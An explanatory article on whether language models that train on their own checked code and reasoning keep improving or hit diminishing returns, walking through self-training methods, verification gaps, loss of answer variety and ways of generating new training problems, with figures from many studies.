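# Will AI models that train on their own output keep improving at programming, or hit diminishing returns?

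## How a model can train on its own output, and what diminishing returns means

A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and can then produce it, including computer code. These models first learned to program from code that people had written and published. Increasingly, they also learn from synthetic data, which is training data that a model produced. The model writes programming problems or solutions, a computer runs the code to find out what works, and developers train the same model, or its successor, on the results. People disagree about whether this keeps improving models that already program well. They disagree partly about the evidence, and partly because they use "training on its own output" and "diminishing returns" to mean several different things.

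Developers had two reasons to train a model on its own output. Models write better code when they train on more of it, but *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation* points out that good human-written code is finite or, at best, slow-growing. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add that human feedback may carry too little information once a model is as capable as the people giving the feedback. For example, reviewers can't teach a model to prefer the better of two programs if they can't tell which one is better.

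### How developers train a model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, code and other material. After each batch, they adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the material slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model can continue a half-written program plausibly, but pretraining doesn't check whether the program would run.

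The next stage is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as programming problems paired with good solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a long time the scores mostly reflected human raters' preferences, which made post-training labour-intensive, but synthetic data has cut some of that labour.

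Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with an automatic check. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method and set the rule that the model earns a reward only if the check finds its answer correct. Whatever does the checking is called the verifier. For a maths problem it can be a comparison with the known answer, and for code it is usually a suite of tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used the method to train a base model without any human examples of reasoning. Over one training run, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

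### The training loop on one programming task

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of meeting start and end times and returns the smallest number of rooms needed. *GASP* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which each problem has a description in ordinary language, a few example tests that the model can see, and some hidden tests. The model writes, say, 16 programs independently. Some crash, and others wrongly treat a meeting that ends at ten o'clock as clashing with one that starts at ten. The computer runs every program against all the tests. If 4 of the 16 pass them all, the model's solve rate on this task is 25%.

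Developers can use that outcome in two ways. They can keep the 4 working programs, discard the rest and fine-tune the model on what remains. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which also learns from the failures. In DeepSeek's version each attempt receives an "advantage", its reward compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each working program therefore scores about +1.7 and each broken one about −0.6. The update makes the model more likely to write programs like the working ones and less likely to write programs like the broken ones. If all 16 attempts had passed, or all 16 had failed, every reward would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

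Then the cycle repeats with other tasks and the slightly changed model. Each update in DeepSeek's run used 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, and the run had 10,400 updates.

The problems can come from people, as in programming contest archives, or from a model. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a method that turns existing code into training environments, each a task packaged with a workspace, tools and a verifier. The method generates tests for these environments and rewards a coding agent when its work passes. In the self-play arrangement that *GASP* builds on, a single model invents problems as the teacher and earns rewards for solving them as the student.

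Programming suits this kind of training because code can be run to check whether it works. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls contest problems "objectively gradable". No comparable test exists for a legal argument or a short story. Running the code also explains how a model can learn from programs it could already write. Nothing in the training data marked which 4 of the 16 programs worked until the tests added that information from outside the model.

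### From Go to programming

The best-known early success of such a loop was in the board game Go. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program that began with random moves and played against itself. Its neural network learned from those games to predict moves and winners, the improved network played the next games, and each iteration made the system a little stronger. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had also overtaken a later version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player. Unlike in programming, the rules of Go always determine a clear winner, and the program always has an opponent of exactly the right strength because it plays itself.

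*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) applied the idea to programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short program that checks an answer, and a model solves it by writing a function whose output passes the check. A model wrote new puzzles in the style of 155 training examples and made 128 attempts at each. The researchers ran the attempts in Python, discarded the failures, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model, then solved 20.6% of unseen human-written puzzles at least once in 100 attempts (a measure called pass@100), up from 7.5%.

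Reasoning models made this loop central to the field in 2024 and 2025. They are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site with chess-style ratings, GPT-4o had a rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a rating of 1,673, in the 89th percentile, for o1, the company's first reasoning model. An early version of o3 reached 2,724, in the 99.8th percentile, after further reinforcement learning. These ratings don't measure the resources needed for each improvement.

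By September 2026 the recipe was in wide use. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes one current version, which collects problems on a large scale, generates synthetic reasoning about them, fine-tunes a model on that reasoning, and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from executed code. A model trained this way, with an added procedure for refining answers during the contest, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems within 50 submissions.

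### Learning from oneself and learning from a stronger model

Synthetic data can come from the model being trained or from another model, and the source matters a good deal. In distillation, developers train one model on the output of a different, usually stronger one. In the 2022 puzzle experiment, GPT-Neo 2.7B reached 20.6% after training on puzzles and solutions that it had generated itself. It reached 38.2% after training on the same number of checked examples from Codex, a much stronger OpenAI model.

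Distillation is a cheap way for a model to catch up with a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that it cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already exists. A small model's sharp improvement after training on a large model's solutions is therefore weak evidence about how much the largest models can improve by training on their own. Distillation and self-improvement are easily confused. The survey by Yang and colleagues, for example, requires a self-improvement loop to run without continuous human supervision but allows teacher models inside it.

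*How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*, a guide to work up to about early 2024, warned that training a model on its own output limits learning to the model's initial abilities and can amplify its errors. A verifier makes the amplified errors less of a concern, at least for code. When Haluptzok and colleagues skipped the correctness check on the Codex data, the trained model solved 21.5% of the test puzzles, compared with 38.2% with the check.

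### Three questions that people run together

One question is whether a single model keeps improving when developers run more rounds of a fixed method. Another is whether each model makes better training data than its predecessor, so that each generation trains on better data than the last. A third is whether there is a research loop, in which AI helps invent better training methods that then produce better AI.

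The answers can differ, even within a single experiment. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the second had added little for the resources it used, which suggests a plateau. But their results also suggest steady improvement as better models write the data, because those models wrote more instructive problems. When they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B on checked data from models of increasing size, its score rose with the size of the model that wrote the data: 15.4% with data from a model about a twentieth as large, 18.9% with data from one about half as large, 20.6% with its own, and 38.2% with Codex's. The experiment did not test the research loop, since people designed the method and it stayed fixed throughout.

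### What diminishing returns means

Returns diminish when each additional unit of some input brings a smaller gain than the unit before. The input has to be specified, because returns can fall for one input while they hold for another. It could be rounds of training, the number of problems, computing power (compute), money or calendar time. For example, a model that already solves nearly all of its training problems will gain little from another round on them, because, as the advantage formula shows, it learns nothing from comparing attempts that all pass. A batch of harder problems might still help it as much as the first batch did.

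Compute is the input people argue about most. If a model scores 20 points with one unit of training compute and gains 10 points each time its developer multiplies compute by ten, its score is $20 + 10\log_{10} C$, where $C$ is compute. The last column of the table shows the scores of another model, whose distance from a ceiling of 60 points halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute (units) | Score, equal steps | Points gained per added unit | Score, ceiling at 60 |
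|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.1 | 40 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.11 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.011 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.0011 | 57.5 |

In the equal-steps case, returns to compute fall steeply. The first 10 points take 9 extra units of compute and the last 10 take 9,000. But the score rises by the same amount each time the developer multiplies compute by the same factor. No real test can follow this pattern for ever, because a percentage score has to level off somewhere. The model with a ceiling improves faster at first, then levels off however much compute its developer adds. OpenAI published a curve for o1 that broadly resembles the equal-steps case. The model's accuracy on AIME problems rose smoothly when plotted against training compute on a scale where equal distances mean equal multiplications.

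The *International AI Safety Report* offers a historical parallel for each kind of slowdown. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery had its golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s. Researchers kept finding new antibiotics after that, but progress slowed and each one took more effort because the easy finds had been used up.

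When inputs grow fast enough, scores can rise steadily even as returns fall. According to the same report, training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. On the equal-steps curve, that adds about 7 points every year, so a chart of scores against dates would show a straight line, even though each year's 7 points take five times as much added compute as the previous year's. Better methods hide the falling returns further. If they make compute two to six times as effective each year, the range the report takes from a 2024 study, the yearly gain becomes 10 to 15 points.

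Progress can also slow when nothing about the learning has changed. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicts that growth in compute for reasoning training will slow from its rapid early pace to the overall rate of about fourfold a year. If a developer went from multiplying compute by ten each year to multiplying it by four, the yearly gain on the equal-steps curve would drop from 10 points to 6.

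Those who expect diminishing returns in programming argue that models get less useful signal from training as they improve, so the same effort teaches them less. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that for coding agents, checking a solution reliably has become harder than producing one, and that the reward can saturate or diverge from what the user wanted. Those who expect fast gains to continue reply that running code yields new information at any skill level. Haluptzok and colleagues saw "no clear limit" to what a model could learn that way, even after their second round had brought little improvement. Those who expect continued gains also expect stronger models and better methods to supply new problems, new checks and more efficient learning as the gains from each fixed training loop shrink.

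## Training on solutions the model has written and checked

In the simplest version of this training, the model repeatedly attempts a fixed set of problems, and developers fine-tune it on the solutions that pass a check. This works because recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. For example, solving a sudoku takes search and backtracking, but checking a finished grid only means looking at each row, column and box.

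### The generation-verification gap

How much a round can teach depends on how much better the selected attempts are than the average attempt. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this margin the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of model $f$'s answers, which is simply its accuracy when answers are either right or wrong. A checker $g$ rates each answer, and a rule gives highly rated answers more weight. The simplest rule keeps every answer above some threshold and drops the others. If $f_g$ stands for the model's answers after this weighting, then

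$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and the answers its checker approves are right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points. Fine-tuning on the approved answers should then raise the model's accuracy by about 15 points, though the training step itself may add or lose some accuracy. When the gap reaches zero, the model has nothing to learn from another round.

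A model that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one percentage point, however good its checker is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the model's remaining error on that problem.

The experiments covered the hardest case for the loop, in which the model checks its own answers. They took base models from several open families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and drew 128 answers to each problem. The same model then judged each answer, for example by giving reasons and a score from 1 to 10. On school maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from this. They solved some problems but couldn't tell which ones they had solved. With the more reliable ways of checking, the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used in pretraining. The absolute gap did not, because stronger models also had fewer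 errors left to remove.

On some tasks, filtering didn't help models of any size. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights (72B) answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than one point. Seeing the right answer among several wrong ones does little to help a model that has never learned the fact. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72B model solved 8.8% and filtering added 17 points, but models of 7B and below gained essentially nothing. The smaller models couldn't check the solutions, even though checking a sudoku is easy in principle.

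Programming is better suited to this kind of training than any of these, because tests do much of the checking and are as reliable for a small model as for a large one. Tests can also pass bad programs, but their results don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Even a perfect check has little to offer on some problems. Suppose a model has solve rate $p$ on a problem and makes eight independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

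$$1-(1-p)^8$$

The gap is this chance minus $p$, the chance of success on a single attempt.

| Solve rate | At least one success in eight | Gap in points | Share of failures removed | Working solutions expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 8% | 7 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 34% | 29 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 94% | 64 | 92% | 2.4 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 | almost 100% | 7.2 |
| 99% | almost 100% | 1 | almost 100% | 7.9 |

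The gap peaks at about 65 points, for problems that the model solves roughly a quarter of the time, and shrinks to zero as the solve rate approaches 0% or 100%. The model learns little from one round on problems it never solves, because none of its solutions pass the check. It also learns little on problems it nearly always solves, because the solutions that pass resemble what it would have written anyway.

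Extra attempts help with hard problems, unless the model has no chance of solving them. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, making 100 attempts instead of eight raises its chance of solving the problem at least once from 8% to 63%, but takes more than twelve times the computation.

The table also suggests why repeated training on a fixed set of problems brings smaller gains. If the model has a 30% solve rate on each of 100 problems, after one round it has a working solution to about 94 of them. If it learned all of those perfectly, later rounds could add at most 6 percentage points on that set, even with a perfect check. Further progress would have to come from skills that carry over to other problems.

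If developers keep every working solution, most of the filtered data will come from problems the model has nearly mastered. As the last column shows, a problem with a 90% solve rate supplies 18 times as many training examples as one with a 5% solve rate.

### Sharpening: getting out what is already there

A model that checks its own solutions also faces a limit in principle. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that a model training only on its own output can't create information it didn't already contain. They argue that such a model can still improve, because it may contain good answers that are hard to extract.

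They call the process sharpening. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the starting model and let $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ measure that model's own confidence in answer $y$ to problem $x$. A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ is one that gives, at least approximately, the answer with the highest confidence:

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The simplest measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to the whole answer. Because a model writes one piece at a time, it can miss its most probable answer even if it always picks the most probable next piece. Suppose it begins a program with a loop 60% of the time and with a sort 40% of the time. If the most likely continuation has a probability of 30% after the loop and 90% after the sort, the whole programs have probabilities of 18% and 36%. A model that always picks the most probable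 next piece would start with the loop and write the less probable program.

Finding the most probable complete answer can take an impractical amount of search, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Developers can do the search during training, so that the model doesn't have to repeat it each time it answers. They sample many answers, keep the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fine-tune the model to give that answer directly. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks. Picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often worked better than building one answer by choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step.

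This account implies that sharpening stops helping once a model reliably gives the answer it is most confident in. If that answer is wrong, sharpening only makes the mistake more consistent. The mathematical results add a condition called coverage, which means that the starting model must already give good answers a reasonable probability. Without coverage, fine-tuning on selected samples fails for the same reason as in the top row of the table. Reinforcement learning can in theory avoid this condition by deliberately exploring answers that the model would rarely try.

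Filtering with tests resembles sharpening in that both choose among programs the model can already write. But tests can reject a program that the model gives a high probability and accept one that it gives a low probability. Training on the programs that pass can therefore correct mistakes the model is confident in, which sharpening alone can't do.

### STaR, ReST-EM and Llama 3

Zelikman and colleagues introduced the best-known early version of this loop for reasoning, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. It starts with problems with known answers and a few examples with the reasoning written out.

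1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. The developers keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. Where the model failed, they show it the correct answer and have it reason backwards to an explanation.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept.
5. The improved model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

Fine-tuning goes back to the original model each time because repeatedly training the latest version can make it fit its own data too closely.

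ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues published in 2023, made the loop simpler and larger. The model writes several solutions to each problem instead of one, and all the correct ones go into the training data. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. ReST-EM first generates and filters solutions while the model stays fixed, then trains the model on that fixed set of solutions. This makes it a form of reinforcement learning that works in large, separate batches, without the constant small updates used for DeepSeek-R1.

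*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared STaR, with one attempt per problem, and ReST-EM, with ten, on the same models. In the first round, STaR produced 5,700 training examples on average and raised accuracy by 1.9 points, while ReST-EM produced 44,700 and raised it by 4.7 points. The tests covered medical questions and school maths, not programming, but the results suggest that a single attempt per problem misses many of the correct solutions a model could produce.

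Evidence about what the check contributes also comes from a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3 405B. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* that synthetic data from the 405B model improved the smaller 8B and 70B models, but training the 405B model on its own unfiltered output made it worse. Meta then built a pipeline that filtered the data by scoring answers with a model and comparing them with known results. The smaller models had improved by distillation from the 405B model. That model had no stronger teacher, so any new information had to come from the filtering.

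### What happens over several rounds

Costello and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of repeating the loop. They used Gemma-2, a family of small open models from Google. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions to every training problem, and the researchers kept one correct solution per problem. These solutions replaced the previous round's data entirely, so the amount of data stayed constant and gains in later rounds couldn't come from having more examples.

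The first four rows of the table below show their results as the percentage of test problems solved on the first attempt. The remaining rows, from Zhong and colleagues, show average accuracy on medical questions and school maths for three Qwen models of 1.5B to 7B parameters. HSIR is the improved method they propose.

| Method and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
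| Gemma-2 2B, school maths | 41.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B, school maths | 66.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B, contest programming | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-2 9B, contest programming | 5.1 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | – |
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 | – |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 | – |
| HSIR, fine-tuning | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 | – |
| HSIR, preference pairs | 62.5 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 73.4 | – |

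In most rows, the first round brings a larger gain than all the later rounds combined. The exception is the 2B model on contest programming, which barely changes. The programming test had only 140 problems, so a rise from 7.6% to 7.9% is less than half a problem, and it is hard to tell slow progress from none. On school maths, the drop in gains after the first round is much too large to be due to chance.

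Checking the solutions mattered here too. The 2B model scored 45.1% after training on its unfiltered maths solutions and 52.5% after training on the filtered ones. The share of problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts fell from 76.0% to 71.6% without filtering, but rose to 83.0% with it.

Zhong and colleagues traced the fading gains to the training data. The 7B model failed all ten attempts at more than 500 of its medical training questions, while most of the examples came from easy questions. We would expect this imbalance from the eight-attempt table. Many correct solutions also contained long stretches of repetitive reasoning, which the next model learned to imitate.

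HSIR addresses both problems. It searches failed attempts for a point where the model had reached the right answer before abandoning it, cuts the reasoning there, and has the model answer immediately. For nearly 70% of the questions that the model failed in all ten attempts, HSIR could turn at least one attempt into a correct solution this way. It also drops correct solutions whose reasoning is too repetitive.

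The researchers then trained the 1.5B model for five rounds on the medical questions. With STaR and ReST-EM, its performance improved at first and then declined, possibly because the model had overfitted to the easy questions. With HSIR, it scored higher and kept improving, but by less each round, which the researchers took as a sign of an upper bound.

In the same study, the researchers also trained the 7B model on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had written for the full set of training problems. Three rounds of HSIR beat this on school maths (91.4% against 87.8%) but did worse on the medical questions (68.7% against 74.0%). A plausible reason is that medical questions depend more on facts, which a model can't obtain by filtering its own answers. HSIR also had some outside help, since every model began with about a thousand of DeepSeek-R1's worked examples.

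The gains ran out sooner when the model checked its own solutions. Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school maths with Qwen models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap could account for, because fine-tuning had taught them to put their answers in the required format as well as to reason better. The same effect may inflate first-round gains in other experiments, including those of Costello and colleagues, who counted a maths answer as correct only if its format matched exactly.

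The longest run, in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), changed the problems as well as the solutions. The researchers had found that ordinary synthetic data improved a Llama model's strong skills but worsened some of its weak ones. Their method, KITE, estimates which skills are weak and has the model write new problems that require them. It then favours problems to which the model gives several different but plausible answers. Each generation adds 500 problems to the training set.

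After five generations, a 3B Llama model's average score on four reasoning tests had risen from 46.3% to 48.4%. Training on the original human data alone gave 47.5%. The researchers continued to nine generations, and scores on every test rose with each generation but by shrinking amounts, which they describe as "continued but diminishing returns".

However, KITE relied on a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to check the answers and correct the wrong ones, so part of the gain may be distillation. Each generation also started again from the same original model, so the nine generations show the effect of a growing training set, not of a model repeatedly modifying itself. The tests contained no programming tasks.

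### More reliable answers, less variety

A model's first-attempt score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, tried to distinguish these two causes. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for five rounds and drew 50 answers per problem in each round. One of their tasks was MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

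The first round of training used human-written solutions. The later rounds used the models' own output and added between 0.4 and 4.6 points on the Python exercises, depending on the model and the training recipe. Across all the tasks, progress levelled off or slightly reversed after four or five rounds. The researchers then gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each test problem that it had failed but a later model had solved, and it solved almost all of them.

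They concluded that the loop had mainly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce. This fits the sharpening account well, although the test is stricter for some tasks than for others. On the multiple-choice task, 64 guesses will nearly always include the right option. A program is much harder to get right by luck, so the Python result is stronger evidence.

Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern. The share of school maths problems that the 2B Gemma model solved within 20 attempts rose from 76.0% to 83.0% in the first round and then stayed there, while its first-attempt score kept rising. On contest programming, the number of problems it solved at least once in 50 attempts went from 8 to 10, then 13, 13 and 11. The early rounds may have extended what the model could do, but the later ones did not.

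As the model becomes more reliable, its answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues measured how much a model's answers differed in wording, meaning and, for maths, the equations used. All three measures fell from round to round, for both correct and incorrect answers. Song and colleagues found a consequence of this when the model checked its own work. Its chance of success within a few attempts rose with each round, but its chance within many attempts fell. A likely explanation is that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them.

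Each round of training reduces the variety available to the next, and checking several attempts helps only if they differ. If a model writes the same wrong program eight times, eight attempts are no better than one. The $1-(1-p)^8$ formula assumes independent attempts, so it overstates the gap between one attempt and eight for a model that has lost variety.

Loss of variety can also hurt performance on unfamiliar problems. Wu and colleagues trained a model on school maths and tested it on harder algebra. Repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions made it worse at the algebra. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised its overall algebra score, but the gain came from the easier problems, and the gap between its scores on easy and hard problems widened.

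### How far this carries over to frontier models

The multi-round experiments used models of 1.5B to 72B parameters, mostly small ones, and some of their findings clearly depend on size. Costello and colleagues ran a single round of their method on models from 1B to 70B. The round removed about 3% of first-attempt failures on school maths for Llama 1B, 18% for Gemma 2B, 44% for Gemma 9B and 60% for Llama 70B. The models came from two families and the amount of data varied, so the exact progression means little. But the overall trend agrees with the growth of the relative gap that Song and colleagues measured, and both results suggest that a stronger model gains more from a round.

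One round of training raised the 70B model's first-attempt score from 78.6% to 91.5%, close to the 92.2% of problems it had solved within 20 attempts before training. A stronger model may use up a fixed set of problems faster for the same reason that it learns more from each round.

In experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap closed about equally fast for the 7B model and the 72B one, so the larger model did not keep improving for more rounds. This result is the best reason to expect that a frontier model will also level off if it works on fixed problems and judges its own answers. It is weaker evidence about the training loops developers run for programming, where tests do much of the checking, the supply of problems grows, and reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts.

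The small models also ran short of useful problems for a different reason. The 9B Gemma model solved 5% of its contest problems on the first attempt, so it rarely had a working program to learn from. Frontier models solve nearly all ordinary programming exercises, so they have few failures left to correct. Both kinds of model need problems that they solve some of the time, and for a frontier model those have to be much harder than any in these experiments.

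## Making new problems of the right difficulty

As a model improves, it always solves a growing share of its training problems, and developers have to find new ones. People wrote the original problems, which came from contest archives and the history of public software projects. Models can now make more, so continued gains depend partly on whether these problems stay useful as the model being trained on them improves.

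### How a strong model uses up its problems

Reinforcement learning of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1 needs a mixture of passes and failures on each problem. If the solve rate is $p$, the chance that a group of eight independent attempts gives such a mixture is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Solve rate | Chance of a mixed group | Attempts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 9 |
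| 0.90 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 24 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 104 |

Raising the model's solve rate from 50% to 75% removes almost none of the training signal, but raising it from 95% to 99% removes about three-quarters of what remains. Larger groups of attempts don't solve this. With 64 attempts at a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, 47% of groups contain both successes and failures, but the model still fails only once in every hundred attempts, and it needs those failures to learn.

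The formula is symmetric, so problems that are too hard waste as much compute as problems that are too easy. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model plant faults in real software projects and a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters try each repair four times. Of 63 groups of attempts, 47 failed completely, 3 passed completely and 13 were mixed. Nearly 80% of the generated tasks therefore gave no training signal, mostly because they were too hard. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 at least once, so at least some of them were fair problems that the weaker model couldn't yet learn from.

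Perhaps developers could improve a model further using problems it already solves. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) collected questions that a small Qwen base model answered correctly in all eight attempts. They ranked the correct solutions, either by asking the model which was better or by measuring how certain the model was of each piece of text as it wrote. Then they trained the model to favour the higher-ranked solutions.

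On long sums, ranking by certainty raised accuracy from 10.6% to 29.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions reached 19.4%. On school maths, the best method without outside help raised accuracy from 67.8% to 71.2%. The model's own judgement was unreliable there, and one way of training on it cut accuracy to 55.4%. The instruction-tuned version of the model already scored 84.3%, and no ranking of solved questions improved that by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

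Passing all eight attempts doesn't prove mastery, since a model that solves a problem 90% of the time will pass all eight 43% of the time. The model may still have been able to learn from some of these questions through ordinary training. The study also used a model of only 1.7 billion parameters and included no programming or reinforcement learning. Still, the instruction-tuned model is the closest case to an already strong model, and it gained almost nothing.

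### Breaking code that works

Public software projects contain many real problems. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer who fixes a fault usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that often comes with new tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the SWE-rebench project turns these into training tasks. The project started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%. Among other conditions, at least one test had to fail before the fix, and every such test had to pass after it.

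SWE-smith gets more tasks from each project by starting with code that works and breaking it:

1. A language model installs the latest version of a project so that its tests run.
2. The system creates faults in four ways. A model adds a subtle error to a function, a fixed rule alters the code (for instance by deleting a loop), a model undoes a real past change, or the system combines several small faults into a harder task that spans several files.
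3. The system keeps a fault only if it makes at least one existing test fail.

One method of making new problems produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 software projects, or roughly 390 per project, according to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025). People still supply the projects and the tests, and stronger models supply example repairs.

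Liang and colleagues trained their Qwen model on a stronger model's work on more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 difficult tasks from real projects, rose from 27.7% to 30.8%. Its score on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, went from 11.0% to 9.8%, a change within the noise. This was one round of distillation, so we can't tell from it how long gains from SWE-smith tasks would last.

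Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, an open-weight model. The DeepSeek-R1 run described earlier drew 32 questions for each of 10,400 updates, so a run of that length would go through all of V3.2's GitHub tasks about 13 times.

A fixed stock of faults also gets easier as the model improves. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that estimates the current model's solve rate on each task and rewrites tasks that are too easy or too hard. In one example, it rewrote a scripting task to lower the estimated solve rate from 74.7% to a projected 49.7%. By the formula above, that would raise the share of mixed groups only from 90% to 99%. Rewriting a task with a 99% solve rate to reach the same target would raise the share from 8% to 99%, so rewriting should help most when a model almost always solves its existing problems.

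### Writing contest problems from scratch

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained models for competitive programming without directly using any human-written problem, solution or test. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. GPT-4o extracts algorithms, data structures and other features from 10,000 existing contest programs, and the pipeline expands the list with related features.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini writes new problems that combine compatible features.
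3. DeepSeek-R1 writes test inputs, and R1 and the large Qwen3-235B write several candidate solutions.
4. The programs run on each input, and the most common output becomes the expected answer. The solution that does best on the resulting tests becomes the training example.
5. GPT-5 attempts every problem, and the researchers discard the 37% that it never solves.

The voting in step 4 gave the right answer 94.7% of the time on existing contest problems. People reviewed 150 of the finished tasks and found that 90% were well defined and 87% of the chosen solutions were correct.

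Step 5 would work poorly for training the strongest available model. The researchers assumed that a problem GPT-5 never solves is probably ambiguous or incomplete, which is reasonable when the student is a much smaller model. But a developer training the strongest model wants problems that the model rarely solves, and this filter doesn't separate very hard problems from broken ones.

The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters on growing sets of problems, with one solution per problem. The table shows its scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. The two middle scores come from The Decoder's *Microsoft-Tsinghua team trains 7B coding model that beats 14B rivals*.

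| Problems | Score | Points gained | Points per 1,000 added problems | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 43.7% | – | – | – |
| 64,000 | 51.3% | 7.6 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 128,000 | 57.2% | 5.9 | 0.09 | 5.9 |
| 192,000 | 62.7% | 5.5 | 0.09 | 9.4 |

The last step is only about 0.58 of a doubling, so its 5.5 points correspond to 9.4 per full doubling.

Returns per added problem clearly diminish. One extra point took about 4,200 new problems in the first step and about 11,600 in the last. The gain per doubling doesn't shrink and even looks largest in the last step, but that increase is probably not real. The paper's main results give the 7B model 60.3%, plus or minus 2.5 points, after fine-tuning on the full set, compared with 62.7% here, so differences of two or three points between steps mean little. A later version of the paper also puts the largest set at 200,000 problems,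 which would lower the last step's gain per doubling to 8.5 points.

A developer who pays people a fixed price per problem should care about the gain per added problem. If models can write problems cheaply enough to double the total every few months, the gain per doubling is a better guide to the pace of progress.

Neither figure measures self-improvement, because the 7B model learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. A frontier model has no stronger model to supply its solutions. The choice of teacher mattered a lot in a separate comparison with 32,000 tasks per group, where the full set of stronger models raised the student from 17.5% to 35.9%, while a single open model with 35 billion parameters raised it to only 27.7%.

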